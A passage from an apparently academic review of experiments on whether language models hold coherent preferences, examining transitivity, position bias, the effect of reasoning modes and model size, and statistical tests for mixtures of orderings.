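In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with choices that the models had to act on. Twenty models chose between two Quora-style questions and then answered the one they had picked. In a second experiment, they chose between professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval collection and began the work. Many of these models score near the top of MMLU, so Wang and colleagues ranked them on a newer composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the Quora-style questions, the cycle rate fell as the index rose (correlation −0.67), so the trend extends to newer models and more realistic choices.

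Part of the correlation comes from models that tend to choose an option because it appears first or second. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the observed choices without correcting for position. When they left out six strongly biased models, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60. For GDPval, it was −0.25 after they left out seven, which is well within what chance could produce. Thirteen models are too few to settle the matter, since the result is compatible with anything from a strong fall to a modest rise.

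Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a chooser with circular preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how far to rely on a model's choices. It doesn't help determine whether weaker models have a latent capacity, since a habit of picking the first option could be hiding a ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues have a different explanation for why a model might choose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They conclude that models express indifference by sticking to one letter when they have to choose. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. But averaging doesn't distinguish indifference from a preference overridden by a habit of choosing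 one letter, and it also hides disagreement between individual answers.

Each explanation probably holds for some models. GPT-4o dropped its habit as soon as the money was clearly worth more than the car, as one would expect of an indifferent chooser. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first GDPval task by odds of 257 to 1. Few preferences between two office tasks could overcome such odds, so indifference is a poor explanation of its answers.

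### Small models near the ceiling

If small models lacked any capacity for coherent preference, they should choose incoherently even when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. For open models, Buchanan and Foster read the network's scores for "A" and "B" directly and averaged over both orders of the options to correct for position.

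Buchanan and Foster's transitivity score covers sets of three portfolios in which the model prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse of both. The score is the share of these sets in which the model's choice between the first and third is consistent with its other two choices. Choosing at random would score about 0.5. Among the open models, scores range from 0.957 for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.994. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a proprietary model, had the lowest score overall, at 0.857. They had to estimate most proprietary models' preferences from repeated answers, which adds noise, though GPT-4o mini still scored 1.000 that way.

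Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly each model responds to differences in value. We can use their estimates to calculate how often a model would choose a portfolio with a 12 per cent return over one with a 10 per cent return when both have a standard deviation of 30 per cent, at temperature 1 and with no position bias.

| Model | Transitivity score | Chance of choosing the better portfolio |
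|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.000 | 57% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.957 | 64% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.983 | 76% |

The small Llama model has an almost perfectly transitive ranking of portfolios, but its sampled answers would barely reflect that ranking on a close comparison like this one. An experimenter who drew one answer per question would find many cycles among similar portfolios and might conclude that the model had no ranking. In both families, the larger model is more decisive but has little room to be more transitive. For this task, the latent reading fits the 8-billion-parameter models well.

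It is less clear how much further that conclusion extends. A portfolio consists of two numbers, and any fixed rule for combining them produces a transitive ranking. A model could apply such a rule to portfolios and still have no ranking of kayaks, carbon taxes and new species in the Amazon. The smallest model that Buchanan and Foster tested has 8 billion parameters, sixteen times as many as the smallest on Mazeika and colleagues' list. The results are evidence against the claim that coherent preference of any kind appears only in the largest models, but they are consistent with a capacity that emerges below 8 billion parameters or extends gradually to harder subjects.

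Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests that small models can also rank more complex things. The paper fitted utilities to models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 93.6 per cent of held-out choices by Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, compared with an average of 94.4 per cent across all seven models. A recent model of modest size can evidently be about as coherent as much larger ones on such questions, so parameter count alone is a poor explanation of the trend.

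The portfolio scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On the same portfolios, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored 0.994, 0.893 and 0.943 for transitivity with three versions of the prompt. That spread is far wider than the difference between the small and large Llama models on the main prompt.

Scores on one other measure, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, appear to fall with size. This measure tests whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added. The score was 0.920 for the small Llama model and 0.763 for the large one, and 0.644 and 0.322 for the two Qwen models. But the score depends on how far the odds move, and they can't move far if a model stays close to fifty-fifty on everything. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be another effect of larger models being more decisive.

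### What else changes between small and large models

Plotting preference coherence against MMLU score doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Bini and colleagues list nearly equal MMLU scores for Llama 3 8B (68.4) and Llama 2 70B (68.9), although the second has almost nine times as many parameters. Meta trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. It can also be unclear which of two models is larger. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it has the higher MMLU score and OpenAI hasn't published its size.

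Comprehension is the most obvious alternative explanation. The 500 outcomes include a rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve and an hour spent writing an essay on Hume's *Treatise*. A model that only half understands these descriptions can't rank them reliably, even if it ranks the outcomes it does understand without error, so its cycles would come from missing knowledge. An experimenter could check this by testing whether each model understands each outcome, then counting cycles only among the outcomes it understands.

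Developers also train their models differently after the initial training on text prediction. Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model to follow each of two chosen attitudes to risk. Its score for treating identical portfolios alike, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both cases. Transitivity reached 1.000 with one target and fell to 0.958 with the other. The number of parameters stayed the same, so a difference in coherence between two commercial models could easily come from their later training. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared chat models with the same models before that training.

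Small models are often not independent of large ones, because developers train them to imitate a larger model's outputs, a process called distillation. Bini and colleagues note that Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro this way. A distilled model may inherit a preference ranking that it would not have formed from ordinary text. Its coherence would show that a network of that size can hold such a ranking, but not that it would develop one without distillation.

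Shared training data creates a related problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also become more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. Larger models may be better at learning a common ranking of outcomes from what people write, in which saving a child ranks above receiving a horse. Their preferences might then be more coherent because they have learned what people think, without any change in their ability to keep preferences consistent. Because of the shared data, the points on these plots are also not independent evidence. Of the 28 open models in the appendix, 23 belong to the Llama or Qwen families.

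In the study by Wang and colleagues, the more capable models were also more likely to have reasoning enabled. The six lowest-ranked models answered without reasoning, while the six highest-ranked always used it or could choose to. The study excluded six models from the Quora analysis for strong position bias, and all six had reasoning off. Its correlation therefore combines the effect of a more capable network with the effect of reasoning before answering.

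Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of these differences, because they usually share much of their training data and method. Mazeika and colleagues had suitable groups of models, including seven from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but their main plots pool all the families.

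## The same models with reasoning switched on and off

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between small and large models. Many recent models are hybrids, and *Thinking Leakage* (2026) explains that a hybrid uses the same weights with and without reasoning. If switching reasoning on makes a small model's preferences coherent, the network was evidently already large enough for coherent preferences, and the model had a latent capacity of some kind.

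It is less clear what that capacity is. The network may already contain a ranking of the options that its immediate answers reflect poorly, in which case reasoning reveals the ranking. Or it may contain no such ranking but be able to work one out when it has room to write, in which case reasoning builds it. If the ranking is already in the network, it should have at least a weak influence on the model's immediate answers, which would not necessarily be true if the model has to build it.

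Hybr
id models also have to learn both ways of answering, so a gap between the two may partly reflect how much the model was trained on each. Switching reasoning off doesn't always stop it, either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 models sometimes carried on reasoning in the answer itself. A forced choice largely prevents this because the model has room for little more than a letter.

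### A hundred ladders of improving outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and tested how preferences respond when an outcome improves by degrees. A model that prefers a bicycle to a concert ticket should also prefer a better bicycle to the ticket. If it picks the ticket over the better bicycle, while still preferring the better bicycle to the ordinary one, its preferences form a cycle.

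Claude Opus 4.6 turned outcomes into ladders of seven rungs, each with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Outcomes that differ only in amount, such as sums of money, were left out, as were those with no clear direction of improvement, such as growth in the number of Hindus. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. To keep a ladder, it had to pick the better of two rungs at least 95 per cent of the time and put all seven shuffled rungs in the intended order. It also looked for rungs that changed something besides the intended property. This last check was lenient, because only 9 ladders passed it outright and another 115 with inconclusive results stayed in. One hundred ladders remained after all three checks.

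Each rung then faced the same 30 fixed statements, with 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. That makes 420,000 questions per model. For any one ladder and statement, the seven win rates form a curve, which should rise or stay level from the worst rung to the best. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models in both settings:

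| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, scored higher with reasoning on than Standard, the largest, did with reasoning off. Mini beat Standard in both settings, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size in either. Two small models with no reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (60.0 per cent) and Ministral with 3 billion (58.2 per cent), also beat every GPT-5.4 model with reasoning off. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. They suggest that distillation may even make small models more coherent than the large models they imitate, though they didn't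 test this.

However, only the GPT-5.4 family made large gains. Opus and Nemotron gained just 4 and 2 percentage points, and GLM lost 9. With reasoning on, Ajayi and colleagues also limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens of output, roughly 110 to 150 words, while the other three models could use up to 3,000 tokens. They discarded any answer without a readable letter. If the limit cut off some answers before the letter, the remaining answers would come disproportionately from comparisons the models found easy, which could raise the score.

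The wording of the question also changed with the reasoning setting. The instruction was to answer with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, and to take time and reason through the question when it was on. The weights were the same, but the results combine the effects of the reasoning mode and the new instructions.

### What strict monotonicity rewards

A curve has six moves from one rung to the next, and it fails if the win rate falls on any of them. If each move succeeded independently with probability q, the pass rate would be q⁶, so Nano's score of about 25 per cent would need a q of only about 0.80. The moves are not independent, because each win rate in the middle of a curve belongs to two of them, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how strict the score is.

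By the same calculation, reasoning cuts Nano's failures per move from about 20 to 9 per cent, Mini's from 10 to 5, and Standard's from 14 to 9. The improvement is still largest for Nano, so the harsh scoring doesn't explain why the smallest model gained most.

A more serious problem is that ties count as passes. If the fixed statement describes a devastating asteroid impact, a coherent model will prefer every bicycle on the ladder to the asteroid, so it will correctly but easily pass with a win rate of 100 per cent on every rung. A model that always answers "A" will also pass, with a win rate of 50 per cent on every rung. Any model whose answers never change along a ladder scores 100 per cent on the test, whether or not it distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones.

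Opus has the flattest curves, with an average win rate that hardly changes from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Ajayi and colleagues also used the Jonckheere–Terpstra trend test to check whether a model chooses the ladder outcome more often as that outcome improves. With reasoning on, Opus had the highest monotonicity score of any model, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0 per cent. At least 22 per cent of its curves therefore passed the monotonicity test without a detectable rise. Opus can tell the rungs apart, since it chose the better one 98 per cent of the time when it compared two from the same ladder directly. It probably ranks many ladders entirely above or entirely below the statement they faced, which is coherent but makes the monotonicity test easy to pass.

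Switching reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all six models. It fell from 86.1 to 76.8 per cent for Nano and from 82.3 to 70.0 per cent for Mini. Some of the gain in monotonicity may therefore come from curves that became flat. For Nano, this can't be the whole explanation if the pass rates and trend rates cover the same curves. With reasoning off, 25.3 per cent of Nano's curves passed the monotonicity test, so at most 25.3 per cent both passed and showed an upward trend. With reasoning on, 58.2 per cent passed and 76.8 per cent showed a trend, so at least 35 per cent did both. The same calculation is inconclusive for Mini and Standard.

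The opposite problem affects a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. It scored 10.1 per cent, although 87.4 per cent of its curves had a significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues scored this version from the probabilities of the answer letters. If they kept those probabilities as fractions, exact ties would be rare and a curve would fail if it fell by even a thousandth, so the score may not be comparable with the others.

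Ajayi and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so repeating each pair 20 times adds little information. Without reasoning, most win rates should be close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A curve can then fail because the model answered by position on one rung but not on the rung below. For example, if the model chooses the bicycle over the ticket in both orders, but answers "A" in both orders when the bicycle improves, the bicycle's win rate drops from 100 to 50 per cent. Reasoning may raise the score mainly by weakening this position bias, as it apparently did when Won and colleagues retested DeepSeek. That would fit the latent reading, because the model would already have had a ranking that the bias obscured.

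### Whether reasoning reveals a ranking or builds one

Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning brings out evaluative structure the model already has rather than creating it. When they grouped the ladders by subject, reasoning helped most where coherence was already strongest. They would expect the opposite if reasoning built coherence. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Standard improved from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species, where it was already most coherent, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. Mini improved from 58 to 86 per cent on global politics, but only from 29 to 36 per cent on personal freedom.

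Some of these categories have few ladders. Religion has only one, which makes 30 curves, so its change from 7 to 10 per cent is a change from two curves to three. Personal freedom has three ladders, and life and species has four. All the curves from one ladder share the same seven descriptions, so one badly written description could lower the score for religion in both settings. The score for global politics, which has seven ladders, is only a little more reliable.

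The comparison across model sizes suggests instead that reasoning builds coherence. Nano was the least coherent of the GPT-5.4 models and gained the most from reasoning, 33 percentage points against 20 for Mini and 17 for Standard. Ajayi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning partly compensates for limited capacity. But if a larger gain in the weakest category would have been evidence that reasoning builds coherence, a larger gain in the weakest model should be too.

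Neither pattern is a good test, because a model can only build a ranking out of considerations it has learned. Writing about saving a species mostly agrees, so a model that reasons about it from scratch should reach much the same verdict each time. The model may reach different verdicts about religion, because people's writing on it conflicts. We should therefore expect larger gains on less disputed subjects whether reasoning builds a ranking or reveals an existing one.

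The direct comparisons between rungs are better evidence for a hidden ranking. With reasoning off, Nano chose the better of two rungs 95.8 per cent of the time, even though it passed on only a quarter of its curves. It could evidently order the rungs without writing anything down. But a model can often do this from words like "excellent" and "poor" in the descriptions. Comparing a good bicycle with a concert ticket requires some way of valuing both, which the ability to rank a good bicycle above a bad one doesn't provide.

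On the rival reading, written steps give the network more computation, which it uses to construct a valuation. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that two ways of extending a model's computation have different strengths. Writing out steps makes it possible to estimate counts by random sampling, while repeating an internal calculation without writing allows efficient parallel calculation. This shows that fixed weights don't imply a fixed set of abilities, though it doesn't show that preferences need written steps.

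A person who can multiply has probably never memorised 47 × 68, but they can work out 3,196 on paper and will get the same answer tomorrow. The written working produces that answer rather than revealing one they already had. A model might compare a bicycle with a concert ticket in the same way, by writing that the bicycle lasts for years and the concert for an evening, and then applying a general preference for lasting benefits. Ajayi and colleagues put each question to the model separately, so it couldn't match its answers to earlier choices. If it built its valuations as it answered, it must have built them in much the same way thousands of times. Something in the network was therefore stable, but it may have been a method of valuing things rather than a ranking of these outcomes.

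A more direct test would compare the model's choices across the two settings. With reasoning off, an experimenter can measure how strongly a model favors one option from the probabilities of the two answer letters, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does for moral trade-offs. If reasoning reveals an existing ranking, the option slightly favored without reasoning should usually win with it, after correcting for the order of the options. If reasoning builds the ranking, the quick answers should predict the reasoned ones poorly, especially for unfamiliar pairs. Ajayi and colleagues compare the coherence of the two sets of answers, which can't separate these explanations.

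Reasoning also leaves some faults in place. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge sources of information, with reasoning on and off. In both settings, all four models gave claims with specious figures about as much credit as claims with plausible ones. More room to write is evidently not enough to make a model apply every standard it might be able to state.

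### Gambles and expected payoffs

Gambles have an advantage over ladders of outcomes, because an experimenter can calculate what a particular rule would choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people in the United States with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. They used three pairs of gambles:

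- a 33 per cent chance of $100, or a 34 per cent chance of $96
- an 80 per cent chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10 per cent chance of $7, or a 20 per cent chance of $4

They presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. Combined with three different requests for an explanation, these variations made 324 questions. They asked every model each question ten times.

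The models fell into two groups. Across all the questions, the choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with those of the payoff maximiser at between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having picked gambles that expose human departures from the theory.

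Maximising expected payoff is a stricter standard than expected-utility consistency. Someone who values money at its square root would value an 80 per cent chance of $5,000 at about 57 (0.8 × √5,000) and a certain $3,500 at about 59. Taking the certain sum is coherent, but it counts as a departure on Ge and colleagues' measure. Their measure of sensitivity to framing has the same limitation, because it is based on whether a chooser swaps options when gains become losses, as a payoff maximiser would. A cautious person might take the certain $3,500 as a gain and also prefer a certain loss of $3,500 to an 80 per cent chance of losing $5,000. That person could be consistent and still score zero on this pair.

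Sensitivity to the order of the options is a better sign of incoherence, since no ranking of gambles depends on which one is listed first. When Ge and colleagues swapped the options, the reasoning models' choices hardly changed, while the conversational models' choices changed a great deal. This suggests that reasoning models have more coherent preferences and are not just less cautious.

Most of Ge and colleagues' comparisons, however, are between models with different weights. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 are different models, and so are DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek Chat. For a closer match, Ge and colleagues paired open models of the same family and size: conversational and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), and conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen3 (30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion). In all three pairs, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was much closer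 to the payoff maximiser. They conclude that this training is a key difference between the two groups. But the versions in each pair still have different weights and tend to differ in how much they write before choosing, so we can't tell from these pairs how much of the effect comes from changes to the network and how much from the written steps.

The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 behaved like a maximiser when the question stated the probabilities, but lost most of that consistency when it had to estimate them from a list of past payoffs. Ge and colleagues estimated how strongly each model's choices respond to differences in value, on a scale capped at 1,000. With stated probabilities, the mathematical version scored 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses, while the conversational version scored 57 and almost zero. With lists of past payoffs, the mathematical version's scores fell to 7 and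 0.8, while the reasoning version of Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, still scored 668 and 585.

Olmo 3's history complicates the idea that training adds a capacity that conversational models lack. Its developers made the conversational version by further training an early copy of the reasoning version. With stated probabilities, that copy scored 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After the first round of conversational training, the scores fell to 309 and 130. The network had been able to choose almost without error, and further training made its choices less reliable. It may have lost the ability, or it may have kept it but learned to answer too quickly to use it. Giving the conversational version instructions and room to reason before it chooses would help show which happened.

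Larger open models were generally closer than smaller ones to the payoff maximiser, and also to people, particularly when the models had to learn from past payoffs. But with stated probabilities, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly identical results, both almost perfectly decisive, so 7 billion parameters are evidently enough for a calculation this simple.

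Ge and colleagues made only one comparison with fixed weights, in which they varied the explanation they requested. They asked each model for a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Most models came closer to maximising payoffs when they gave a one-sentence explanation. The mathematical explanation often helped them less, or not at all.

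This pattern seems to count against the view that writing more leads to better choices, but the prompt asked for the letter "plus" an explanation. A model that answers in that order chooses before it explains, so the explanation can't add computation to the choice. Any improvement must then come from the request itself, which would be evidence of a latent capacity that a change of wording can bring out. A model that explained first would have benefited from the extra steps. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the two orders separately, so the result fits either account.

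### Four axioms and some prices

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, directly tested whether language models satisfy the axioms behind expected-utility theory. They switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with the weights fixed. They also compared the conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo 3, which have different weights, and included Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning mode. Every question allowed the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent", and the models always gave their most probable answer.

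For completeness, a model had to make the same choice between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, when their order was swapped. For transitivity, it compared three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth with the result that someone dies, and staying silent with the same result. The other two axioms concern gambles. Continuity requires a chooser to switch from a sure thing to a gamble at some point as the gamble improves, and not switch back. Tak and colleagues offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize into two gambles not reverse the preference between them. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67 per cent chance of $30 to a 67 per cent chance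 of $20, if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Tak and colleagues report that, across model families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often with reasoning on. For completeness and transitivity, this is evidence about coherence. For continuity and independence, however, the prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. In the example above, a model following that instruction should switch to the gamble when the chance of $30 passes 50 per cent, and it can find that point by calculating expected values, whatever its own preferences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains a chooser's behaviour, so a model that follows an objective in its instructions can score as well as one with stable preferences of its own.

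Another of their experiments did not give the models a goal. The models chose between a sure sum and a gamble in 320 combinations of amounts and probabilities, such as $50 for certain against a 40 per cent chance of $131, which is worth $52.40 on average. With reasoning on, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters switched sharply to the gamble as soon as its average value exceeded the sure sum. Models that answered without reasoning often chose the gamble at about the same rate whether its average value was above or below the sure sum.

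The comparison uses each model's most probable answer, so even a slight but consistent preference for the better bet would make the model choose that bet every time. The switch would then look as sharp as it does with reasoning. The flat results therefore suggest that the quick answers contained no ranking by average value, or one too weak to outweigh the effects of option order and wording, which Tak and colleagues varied. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that reasoning can build a ranking. We should expect it to do so here, because comparing the two options requires multiplication.

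The written steps don't always determine the choice. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters when it had to choose between $20 and $30. The reasoning goes back and forth over whether an AI can have preferences about money and concludes that the right response is "Indifferent". The model then answered "B", the $30, so the sensible preference appeared despite the written argument. One example can't show how often this happens.

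A model can also choose coherently between gambles but set incoherent prices. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell a small item, such as a mug or an umbrella, and the highest price at which they would buy one. With reasoning on, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters would buy for $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17. A trader could sell it an item at the higher price, buy it back at the lower one, and make $2.72 each time. People usually make the opposite error, asking more for what they own than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues suspect that training to be helpful makes models name a fair price instead of one in their own interest, but the selling price stayed below the buying price when the researchers described the sale differently.

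Choices about time are a partial exception to the rule that reasoning matters more than size. Tak and colleagues offered models a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and estimated how much extra money each model required to wait. With reasoning on, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters required less extra money for longer delays, which makes little sense on any standard theory. Most of the other models also failed to show a sensible pattern, including several with reasoning on, so neither reasoning nor size guarantees one. But Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters required more money for longer delays whether reasoning was on or off, so it did better on this task without reasoning than the smaller model did with it.

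## Statistical tests of whether inconsistent choices are random

Psychologists have tests for whether a person's inconsistent choices come from one ranking with random errors, from several rankings used at different times, or from comparisons that follow no ranking. Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models.

### Transitivity when choices vary

Transitivity is a rule about fixed preferences, so it must be restated for a model whose choices vary. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) are both at least ½, then P(x ≻ z) is also at least ½. Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. If a model picks the parrot over the bicycle 80 per cent of the time and the bicycle over the ticket 70 per cent of the time, it must pick the parrot over the ticket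 at least 50 per cent of the time to pass the weak test and at least 80 per cent to pass the strong one.

The weak test allows for slips around a single ranking, but a chooser with several rankings can fail it even if each one is transitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. When her choices from all three days are pooled, the majority preferences form a cycle.

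A mixture of orderings is a model of this kind, in which the chooser draws one transitive ranking for each choice. It still restricts the frequencies. If 90 per cent of the draws put the parrot above the bicycle and 90 per cent put the bicycle above the ticket, at least 80 per cent must do both, and those draws also put the parrot above the ticket. In general,

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

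for every three options. With more than five options, a mixture must meet further conditions as well.

| Parrot over bicycle | Bicycle over ticket | Parrot over ticket | Weak test | Strong test | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% | passes | passes | yes |
| 100% | 69% | 84% | passes | fails | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | fails | no |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | yes |

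The same choices can fit both a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings. In the random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the option with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time, so the choices pass the weak test. Each draw of utilities also puts the options in some order, so the choices fit a mixture as well.

### Seven open models on four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether one ordering plus noise could explain the choices of seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In two of the four tasks, which have correct answers, the models chose which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. Each task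 has 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders under four wordings.

The test measures how far choices fall short of strong transitivity. If a model picks x over y every time but x over z only 84 per cent of the time, the shortfall for that set of three is 0.16. Some shortfall will arise by chance, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how much to expect. They scored each item by its average win rate, fitted a rising curve that predicts the probability of choosing the higher-scoring item from the gap between the two scores, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases, and it was still larger when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately.

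They then fitted a mixture in which each ordering has its own scores and its own rate of purely random answers. They summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering accounts for every choice and 2 if two orderings share the choices equally. Human answers to the car dilemmas split 59, 26 and 15 per cent between three orderings, which gives an effective number of about 2.6.

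| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The fitting procedure didn't converge properly in the four cases with an asterisk. It allowed no more than five orderings, so a value of 4.9 means that the fit used nearly as many as it could. In tests on simulated data, the procedure became less reliable when there really were five orderings.

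To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and car dilemmas. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though several models appeared to need two or more orderings there.

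### What the rejection covers

Chawla and colleagues write that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices. Their test supports a narrower claim, which they also make, that no single ordering can explain the choices if the noise has the same distribution for every option. They treat strong transitivity as a property of all random utility models, including Thurstone's. It does follow from equal noise, but it need not hold in the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each option its own variance.

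Suppose the parrot, the bicycle and the ticket have mean values of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The ticket's standard deviation might be larger because the model has no information about who is playing at the concert. The formula given earlier gives a noise of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, for a comparison of the parrot and the bicycle, and about 2 for any comparison with the ticket. The model therefore picks the parrot over the bicycle almost every time, the bicycle over the ticket 69 per cent of the time, and the parrot over the ticket 84 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity requires the parrot to beat the ticket nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the model fails the test even though its mean values form a single fixed ranking.

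He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, show that Thurstone's model guarantees only an intermediate condition, moderate transitivity. In this example, that condition requires the parrot to be picked over the ticket more than 69 per cent of the time. They also cite an experiment in which people judged which of two rectangles was larger. Two rectangles had equal areas, and people split evenly between them. People picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the other. These choices violate strong transitivity because some pairs are harder to compare than others, not because people had several orderings of area.

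Chawla and colleagues' null model also makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores, so it can't represent an item whose value is unusually uncertain. Rejecting it therefore doesn't reject the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 3 12B's choices on three of the four tasks, yet on all three it violated strong transitivity by more than the null model allows. The same is true of every other case in which the mixture needed only one ordering. Multiple orderings can't explain the violations in these cases, but unequal noise across items could.

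Noise that differs between items might also explain some of the apparent mixtures. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, in 3rd place in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. About 14 per cent of the sets of three that included Denver violated strong transitivity, against an average of 6 per cent. The model may switch between several rankings of cities, or it may have one ranking and make very noisy choices about Denver. Telling these apart would require comparing the mixture with a single ordering that allows each item its own variance. Chawla and colleagues compared it only with single orderings that assume equal noise, though they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

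A true cycle is stronger evidence, because no set of means and variances can make a majority favour x over y, y over z and z over x. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If those majorities are real, the random utility model can't explain them. But 50 items make 19,600 sets of three, and a few cycles will appear by chance wherever a language model is close to indifferent. Their tables don't include a count of majority cycles, so it is unclear how common these cycles are.

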